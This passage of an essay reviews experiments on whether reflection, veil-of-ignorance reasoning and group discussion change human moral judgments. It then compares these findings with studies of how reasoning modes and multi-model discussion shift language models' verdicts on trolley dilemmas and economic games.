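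Participants first rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was the switch case, and the other was either a footbridge case, with a push, or a "drop" case, in which a lever drops someone into the trolley's path. They then judged two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying. The study measured how order and wording affected these judgments.

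| Judgment | One presentation | The other presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gave push and switch the same rating | 24% (switch first) | 45% (push first) |
| Gave drop and switch the same rating | 46% (switch first) | 70% (drop first) |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The order of the cases mainly affected ratings of the switch case. People who judged it first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side of neutral. Those who had just judged pushing or dropping someone rated it 4.2 on average, apparently because they wanted to treat the two cases alike.

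Reflection did not detectably reduce any of these effects, and neither did a philosophy degree, familiarity with the cases, a stable prior opinion or claimed expertise on the problems. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that the order of the cases affects philosophers too.

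The null result for reflection is more informative than many in this literature because the reflection group did spend more time on the cases. They typically took 98 seconds over the first trolley case and the control group 49, a difference much longer than the enforced wait. The sample was also large, and based on the sensitivity Schwitzgebel and Cushman report, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the order effect from 30 percentage points to 15, and a similar chance of detecting a fall in the framing effect from 52 points to 39. It could easily have missed smaller reductions, so reflection of this kind might help a little, but it doesn't eliminate framing effects.

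Reflection did change the verdicts, but in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. People told to reflect judged the drop about 0.4 standard deviations more harshly and the push about 0.2 more harshly, while their judgments of the switch did not reliably change. They were therefore less likely to rate the two cases equally (39%, compared with 54% of the control group). Reflection made their judgments less accurate by a utilitarian standard and more accurate by a deontological one, and it made no detectable difference to their stability.

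Deliberation may fail to remove such effects because people reason from the verdict they already have. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. The order had changed their verdicts, and some of them apparently then adopted the principle that fitted. The 2015 study did not replicate this difference (59% and 62%), so it may have been due to chance. But in that study, 32% of philosophers who had read about a drop said that harming someone face to face is better than harming from a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about a push. If people adjust their principles to fit a verdict that the wording or order produced, further thought will make them more confident without making them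 more reliable.

The 2015 study tested only two families of cases, on academics who had answered an email. Each participant saw one version of each problem, so they could notice an inconsistency only by imagining the other version. Participants were asked to do this, but evidently few did it well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or changing how choices are presented, might work better than urging people to think.

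### Good arguments and time to consider them

Deliberation might help people more if they had something new to deliberate about. To test this, Paxton, Ungar and Greene used Haidt's story about the brother and sister in the second experiment of *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012). The story suits the test because people often maintain their condemnation after they run out of reasons for it.

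Participants read the story and then either a strong or a weak argument that the couple had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved because inbreeding harms children, which gives no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. The weak argument was that their lovemaking increased the amount of love in the world. Some participants judged the couple immediately, and others had to wait two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among participants who had to wait.

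This result bears on accuracy because people with time to think responded to the quality of the argument they had read, which is part of reasoning well. If time had simply made them more lenient, approval would have risen with both arguments, and that would not bear on accuracy in the same way. The result also fits the evidence that reasons influence people more while they are forming a judgment than after they have committed to one, since participants read the argument before giving their verdict.

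The evidence is thin, however. The sample was 142 people from a Harvard participant pool, according to Sykora et al., in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*. With only about 35 people in each of the four groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the difference between the strong and weak arguments was about 0.9 standard deviations larger after a delay than without one. The experiment also used one story and one pair of arguments, so nobody knows whether the effect would appear with others. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a web page that tracks replications of the paper, lists two failures. Both concern the puzzles that Paxton's group used as a prime in their first study, so the argument experiment still needs a replication.

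The people persuaded by the strong argument may also not have ended up with a more accurate view. The argument traces an intuition to its evolutionary origin and infers that the intuition does not apply, much as Greene does with the footbridge. Someone who thinks incest is wrong because it damages family relationships will say the argument misled those people. The experiment shows that time helped people tell a better argument from a worse one. This would usually help them reach better conclusions, but not if the better argument has a false premise.

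### Thinking from behind a veil of ignorance

Experimenters can also tell people how to think about a case. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. As *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains, people who don't know their own circumstances cannot choose principles to favour themselves.

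Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, applied the idea to specific dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge case, for example, a participant first imagines that she is equally likely to be any of the six people affected and says what she would want the decision-maker to do. She then judges the ordinary version of the case. A control group judges only the ordinary version.

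People who had done the exercise gave more utilitarian answers to the ordinary dilemmas. Huang and colleagues found the same for a medical dilemma, a policy on self-driving cars, and a real donation, where participants became more likely to choose the more effective of two charities. They report that the effect does not come from anchoring on the first answer, thinking about probabilities, or taking other people's perspectives in general. Unlike the philosophers who were told to reflect, these participants were given a particular line of thought, and it moved them in a predictable direction. Ng and colleagues asked people to think about reasons and found a small shift towards moral norms. The content of deliberation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

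Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the results further support consequentialism. This is doubtful, because the exercise turns the utilitarian answer into the self-interested one. Behind the veil, a participant has a five in six chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a one in six chance if he is not, so anyone who wants to live will prefer the push. Rawls rejected utilitarianism, and he denied that people behind the veil should assume equal chances of being anyone.

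The same arithmetic would also favor killing a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. Anyone who thinks this is plainly wrong has a reason to distrust the exercise as a test of what is right, even if it is useful for removing bias. Greene can reply that people behind the veil would consider how frightening it would be to live in a society that allowed such killings. That reply is reasonable, but it requires those people to think about much more than their odds among six people.

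The exercise also has the same structure as an order effect, since answering one question changes how people answer the next. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count the change as a bias when judging the footbridge first makes people harsher about the switch, while Huang and colleagues count it as an improvement when judging from behind the veil makes people more willing to push. The difference is that most people regard impartiality as relevant to the dilemma and the order of two stories as irrelevant. That seems correct, but it is a moral judgment that we can't derive from the experiments.

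The case that deliberation improves moral judgment is stronger where veil-of-ignorance reasoning removes a bias that people would disown. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people whether doctors with too few ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants tended to oppose this. When the researchers asked people to imagine not knowing whether they were younger or older, people became more favourable to saving the young, and the older participants' opposition reversed. The result held in a preregistered study of 414 people and again in one of 1,276.

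Few people would argue that a policy is fair because it benefits their own age group, so removing that influence makes their judgments more accurate by a standard most of them accept. Whether doctors should favour the young is still an open question. An impartial person might think that every patient deserves an equal chance of a ventilator, but the exercise makes that view harder to reach, because people who imagine being a patient of unknown age ask which policy would give them the longest life. To test how much of the shift comes from impartiality, researchers could use a different impartial exercise, such as asking participants to hear each patient's strongest complaint against the policy, and check whether the older participants change their minds in the same way.

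## What the human evidence predicts about machine deliberation

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly. Many current models can answer a moral question at once or write out intermediate reasoning first, sometimes at great length. Models trained to write out such reasoning are called reasoning models. If the written reasoning works like human deliberation, each account of human moral judgment predicts how it will change a model's verdicts.

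### Five predictions

On the corrective model, longer reasoning should make an AI more utilitarian. If the effect is as large as in the pooled experiments on people, an AI that approves of half of all sacrifices when it answers immediately should approve of about 53% or 54% after reasoning.

De Neys's hybrid account implies that the quick answer already reflects the number of lives at stake, so longer reasoning should mostly produce a fuller justification for that answer. A model that behaved like the participants in Bago and De Neys's two-response study would change about one verdict in six after deliberating.

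On the single-process view, more reasoning gathers more considerations of the same kind, so it should change verdicts only in close cases and make the others firmer. Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in a person because they can ask the model the same question hundreds of times. Suppose a model that answers immediately approves of one sacrifice 80% of the time and of another 20% of the time. If longer reasoning works like moving the thresholds from three steps to five in the simplified accumulation model, approval will rise to 91% in the first case and fall to 9% in the second. The corrective account, with the effect size found in people, predicts a rise in both, to about 83% and 23%. The two accounts therefore predict changes in opposite directions only in the second case.

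If Gawronski and his colleagues are right that thinking about reasons strengthens respect for norms, deliberation should make a model slightly less willing to do what a norm forbids and slightly more willing to do what a norm requires. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation will reduce cooperation in one-shot games, but not in games where cooperating can benefit the player.

| Account | Effect of longer reasoning | Size in people | What would have to hold for a model |
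|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective model | More utilitarian verdicts | 3 or 4 points from a baseline of 50% | The quick answer leans towards rejection, and the reasoning supplies a cost–benefit case that overrides it |
| Hybrid account | Few changes, fuller justification | About 16% of verdicts change | The quick answer already reflects both the norm and the numbers |
| Single process | Firmer verdicts, changes in close cases | Not measured | The reasoning adds considerations like those behind the quick answer |
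| Norm sensitivity | Closer adherence to norms | About 2 points in each type of dilemma | The reasoning looks for reasons that others would accept |
| Social heuristics | Less one-shot cooperation | About 1 point, possibly none | The quick answer reflects a cooperative habit, and the reasoning serves the model's own payoff |

None of these accounts predicts a large change. If a model went from never approving of pushing the man to approving half the time, the change would be in the direction Greene's theory predicts but more than ten times as large as the one in people, so something other than the human process would probably be responsible.

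### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of the techniques that changed how people think reduced their deliberation. The question about models is usually whether adding a great deal of reasoning changes an already competent answer, and human studies provide much less evidence about that.

Letting a model reason at length is more like giving a person pencil and paper than like removing a distraction, because the model writes text and then uses it as further input. A person who is memorising a dot pattern while judging a dilemma has less working memory for the facts of the case. A model that answers at once already has the whole dilemma in its input, and nothing competes for its capacity.

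*CORDA* (2026), a test of how models rank different kinds of harm, reports that models easily followed an instruction to avoid harming anyone directly, but were inconsistent when told to minimise the proportion of people harmed, which requires comparing the options. Longer reasoning could therefore make a model more utilitarian just by improving its arithmetic, rather than by overriding an impulse. Better arithmetic is unlikely to matter when the choice is between five lives and one.

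Greene's mechanism also needs an aversion to harm, but a model's quick rejection of a sacrifice probably comes from training that developers use to stop models from endorsing harm. *CORDA* found that nearly all the models it tested put avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm unless instructed otherwise, and it links this to such training. The resulting behavior looks like a human aversion. But developers also shape how models reason, so the same amount of reasoning could strengthen or weaken this default. Longer reasoning will probably strengthen it if they reward a model for checking its answer against a list of rules, and weaken it if they reward the model for adding up expected outcomes.

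The way people deliberate also affects their moral verdicts, since thinking about reasons and thinking from behind a veil of ignorance moved those verdicts in opposite directions. But experimenters prompted participants to think a certain way for a few minutes, while developers train a model in a style of reasoning that it uses on every question.

However, models learn from text written by people with ordinary human intuitions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model could absorb the link between emotional language and moral verdicts without feeling anything. They added emotions to short descriptions of everyday conduct. For example, a narrator who bought a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one did so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated each version for acceptability from 1 to 7. Positive emotions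 raised one model's average rating by 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. Larger models' ratings changed much less.

Human raters showed no such systematic shift. The models had apparently learned an association from human writing and applied it where people do not. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found a similar mismatch in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They asked 132 people and 22 models whether someone should break a moral rule, and varied the circumstances. People became most willing to break the rule when doing so would help someone close to them (12 percentage points), and were least affected when the text stated the good consequences (8 points). Most models responded most strongly to the consequences.

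Training on human text gives models something like human moral judgment, but their judgments are not sensitive to the same things. Anyone applying Greene's account of the footbridge dilemma to a model should first check that the model distinguishes pushing someone from using a switch for the same reasons people do.

Models' training data also includes discussions of the dilemmas. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, points out that trolley cases are common in textbooks and blogs, so a model may repeat the philosophers' consensus without working anything out. Even a model that writes two pages about the footbridge may be reproducing a seminar discussion, including Greene's theory of why people refuse to push.

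### The same model with and without reasoning

Madur's comparison is the cleanest because it changes only the reasoning setting. In April 2026 Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, first with reasoning switched off (or at its minimum, for Gemini) and then at a light setting. The scenarios included 15 trolley-type dilemmas and cases about loyalty, taboo, policing and medical triage. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose a label for their own ethical framework from six options, such as "utilitarian" and "deontological".

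| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so Claude's reasoning was about 25 words long and Qwen's about 2,000. Claude's stable verdicts are therefore almost no evidence of how long reasoning affects judgment. Even with its long reasoning, Qwen changed fewer than one verdict in ten.

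This pattern seems to fit the hybrid account, since every model changed its label more often than its verdict. But part of the change is noise. When Madur repeated a question in the same mode, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the label on 4 to 22. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so reasoning may have changed even fewer verdicts than the table shows.

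The changes were concentrated where the models had disagreed. Their quick verdicts differed on 21 scenarios, including footbridge variants and torture to find a bomb. Reasoning changed the amount of agreement on at least 14 of these, compared with 4 of the 79 scenarios on which the quick verdicts had been unanimous. The single-process view predicts this, if disputed scenarios tend to be close calls for the individual models too.

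Madur also reports that reasoning brought the models closer together on the disputed scenarios. Out of ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. This is weak evidence that reasoning leads to consensus, because Madur chose those scenarios for their disagreement. If some of that disagreement was due to chance, a second measurement would show less of it even without reasoning. Agreement on the unanimous scenarios fell, but it had no room to rise. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement barely changed (0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

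Reasoning also did not make the models consistently more likely to label themselves utilitarian. DeepSeek chose the utilitarian label 43% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. GPT-5.5 went from 30% to 34%, but it also chose the deontological label slightly more often. The other three models were stable. None of these shifts is statistically reliable. Sauter and Schirmer ran their main tests with reasoning switched off and found only marginal differences when they switched it on for comparison.

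Madur's scenarios also offer a small test of stability, one sense of accuracy. In ten sets of three scenarios, only a personal detail such as nationality or religion changed. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave different verdicts within three of the sets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen within two. With reasoning, each of the three did so within one. Madur calls this total improvement of four sets substantial. It is promising but could easily be due to chance. With reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek also became slightly less consistent when only the wording changed, each giving different verdicts on one pair out of ten.

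### Reasoning models compared with other models

Other researchers have compared reasoning models with models that answer at once. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley dilemmas than GPT-4o. They asked whether smarter models would become more utilitarian in general. In March 2026, Himmelreich repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, 2026).

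The original question named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried a version that described the case and one that asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 answers.

| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
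|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

In the switch case, the supposed effect of reasoning disappears. GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the original question because it refused or avoided a clear answer 69% of the time. When the question described the case or asked about permissibility, all four models approved almost every time.

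The footbridge results are closer to what the corrective model predicts. When the question described the case, the reasoning models often approved of pushing and the other two never did. But the gap was 43 to 71 percentage points, while the human evidence predicts a gap of only a few points. The models also differ in much more than reasoning, since OpenAI trained them separately. o3 approved 43% of the time with one wording and 9% with another, so the wording mattered about as much as the supposed effect of reasoning.

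The 92% for GPT-4o-mini is also suspect. It resembles a human pattern, since people can find a sacrifice permissible without thinking that anyone ought to carry it out. But Himmelreich found that in the switch case this model answered "Yes" even when he reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so some of its approvals may come from a tendency to answer "Yes".

GPT-4o's answers also changed from one date to another. It gave the utilitarian answer to the original switch question 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, although Himmelreich used the same version of the model and the same question. He suspects that OpenAI changed the systems it runs around the model. An experimenter who tested the model without reasoning one week and with reasoning the next might have mistaken such a change for an effect of deliberation.

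In economic games, the difference between ordinary and reasoning models looks more like the original human claim. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, which cooperated less and was less willing to punish others for breaking norms. In repeated four-player public goods games, groups that included o1 became less cooperative over time and earned less in total. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game in which players could join an institution that imposes sanctions. Ordinary models almost never kept their money while others contributed, but reasoning models did this much more often.

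The first study takes its title from the 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, and its results resemble that paper's more than the later human evidence. But they fit the social heuristics hypothesis poorly. Under that hypothesis, deliberation should not reduce cooperation in repeated games or games with sanctions, because cooperating there can benefit the player. The reasoning models cooperated less anyway and earned less.

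A more likely explanation is that the reasoning models contribute nothing, the textbook solution to a one-shot game, in games where that solution does not fit. *Corrupted by Reasoning* lists payoff maximisation and game-theoretic equilibrium among the strategies the models wrote down. If so, the cause is what the models have learned to calculate, and a model trained on different problems might cooperate more after reasoning. To find out, researchers would need to switch reasoning on and off in the same model, because these studies also compare models that differ in other ways.

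### When people discuss dilemmas in groups

Discussion is another way to extend deliberation, and Haidt thought it was the main way people change their moral views. Several experiments have found that groups are more willing than individuals to approve of a sacrifice. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) compared people's individual judgments with the judgments groups reached by consensus. According to the paper's highlights, reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2021), the consensus was more utilitarian, but discussion did not change members' individual views.

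This is a problem for Haidt, who would expect a good discussion to change minds. It also shows that a group's verdict can shift without any individual reaching a new view by reasoning. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found that groups were less stressed than individuals after judging the dilemmas, so being in a group may make it easier to endorse something unpleasant. Other researchers have suggested that groups reason better, or that feeling connected makes members more willing to sacrifice someone outside the group.

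In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used the CNI model to find out how the two differ. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ in their sensitivity to norms or their reluctance to act. This fits Greene's pairing of deliberation with outcomes better than most of the load experiments do, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that groups simply worry less about breaking rules.

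Discussion does not always favour the greatest total benefit, though. In an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda, people dividing limited resources paid more attention to the worst-off after a group discussion.

### When models discuss dilemmas in groups

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether groups of models shift in the same way, using GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, and the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3. In the solo condition, a model considered a dilemma alone and rated the action's acceptability from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. In each round, every copy responded to the conversation, reconsidered its position if needed, and gave a rating. At the end, each copy wrote a private reflection with a final rating. The researchers ran every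 trial three times.

The groups gave higher ratings than the solo models. In personal dilemmas, the odds that a rating would exceed any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. If half of the solo ratings were above 4, for example, about 64% of the group ratings would be. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Pairs and trios did not differ reliably, although GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in trios. Gemma 3 changed most, and the two reasoning models changed too, so reasoning before answering did not prevent the shift.

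This matches the human result in that both kinds of group approved more and the effect in models appeared in the personal dilemmas that Greene thinks arouse the strongest aversion. To find out why, the researchers gave the models further tests, including the CNI dilemmas and the questionnaire that separates impartial beneficence from willingness to harm. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting of an action only when it broke a norm and produced the better outcome. Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of outcome-maximising actions, but also of some with the worst outcomes, which no utilitarian would endorse. Agreement with impartial beneficence rose in all six models.

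Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that human groups shift because they care more about consequences, while model groups shift because they become less sensitive to norms or more impartial. The difference between people and models is plausible, but the evidence for these reasons is weak. In the pooled data, ratings rose significantly for only one type of dilemma, in which the action both respects the norm and does more good (*p* = 0.045). The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, the human pattern. Under the CNI model's equations, however, greater sensitivity to consequences should raise approval of the standard sacrifice even more. With Ng and colleagues' estimates for participants who did not think about reasons, raising *C* by 0.10 adds about 8 points to approval of the standard sacrifice and only about 2 to approval of the other type. Some of the coefficients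 for individual models also have the opposite sign from the paper's description, so the direction of those changes is uncertain.

The group condition also changed more than one thing. The shift might come from length, since the copies wrote and read several times as much text as a solo model, or from pressure to agree, or from an argument that one copy happened to make early on. Having a solo model argue with itself for six rounds would help separate these explanations. The researchers looked for features of the discussions that predict utilitarian shifts in people, such as emotional or abstract language, but these did not explain the change in models.

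Whether discussion changes models' moral judgments matters in practice, for example when several copies of a model advise on a medical case. A tester who finds a single copy reluctant to endorse harm cannot assume that three copies in discussion will be equally reluctant.

### How to test the predictions properly

A sound experiment would test the same model with no reasoning, a little, and a great deal. The experimenter would record how much the model wrote, since a "light" setting meant 25 words for one of Madur's models and 2,000 for another. The model should judge the dilemmas in a random order on several days, with every setting used each day, so that a change like the one Himmelreich saw is not mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

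The content of the reasoning needs testing too. The model could write freely in one condition, list reasons that would justify its answer to others in a second, and compare the outcomes in a third. In a fourth, it could write an equally long text about something else before answering. If only listing justifications increased adherence to norms, that would parallel the finding by Ng and colleagues. If writing the unrelated text changed verdicts as much as the other conditions did, the effect would have little to do with deliberation.

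Each scenario should appear in the four versions that Gawronski and Ng use for the CNI model, so that the experimenter can tell whether reasoning changed *C*, *N* or *I*. The congruent versions, in which the norm and the outcomes favour the same answer, would also reveal whether a model answers yes to everything. *I* is the hardest of the three to estimate reliably. Ng and colleagues note that when people retake the test, their estimates of *C* and *N* are fairly stable (correlations above 0.80), but the estimate of *I* is much less so (0.41).

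Because a model can answer the same question thousands of times, the number of scenarios matters far more than the number of answers. Suppose the effect of reasoning varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 3 points, the size found in people, an experimenter needs at least (2.8 × 10 / 3)², or about 87 scenarios. Detecting a change of 1 point takes about 784. The scenarios should be new, since a model may have read discussions of the old ones. Even then the result would apply only to the model tested, just as a thousand answers from one person would describe only that person.

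Every scenario also needs reworded copies. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of each question, put the two possible answers in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times, which gives 60 answers per scenario. They had a second program sort out unclear answers. Studies should count refusals separately, because a model that stops refusing when it reasons answers more often but isn't necessarily more utilitarian.

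The experimenter should then score accuracy separately from the share of utilitarian verdicts. Four measures would not assume that either moral theory is true:

- whether the model gets the facts of the case right, such as who will die under each option;
- whether its verdict stays the same when only the wording, or a detail that nobody considers relevant, changes;
- whether it follows a principle that the experimenter has assigned, as in *CORDA*, where the instruction settles which answer is correct;
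- whether it gives more weight to a strong argument than to a weak one.

Reasoning might well improve these scores without changing how often the model approves of a sacrifice. It might also raise approval from 50% to 54% while making the model's answers depend more on the wording. An experimenter who counted only utilitarian verdicts would report only the rise in approval.
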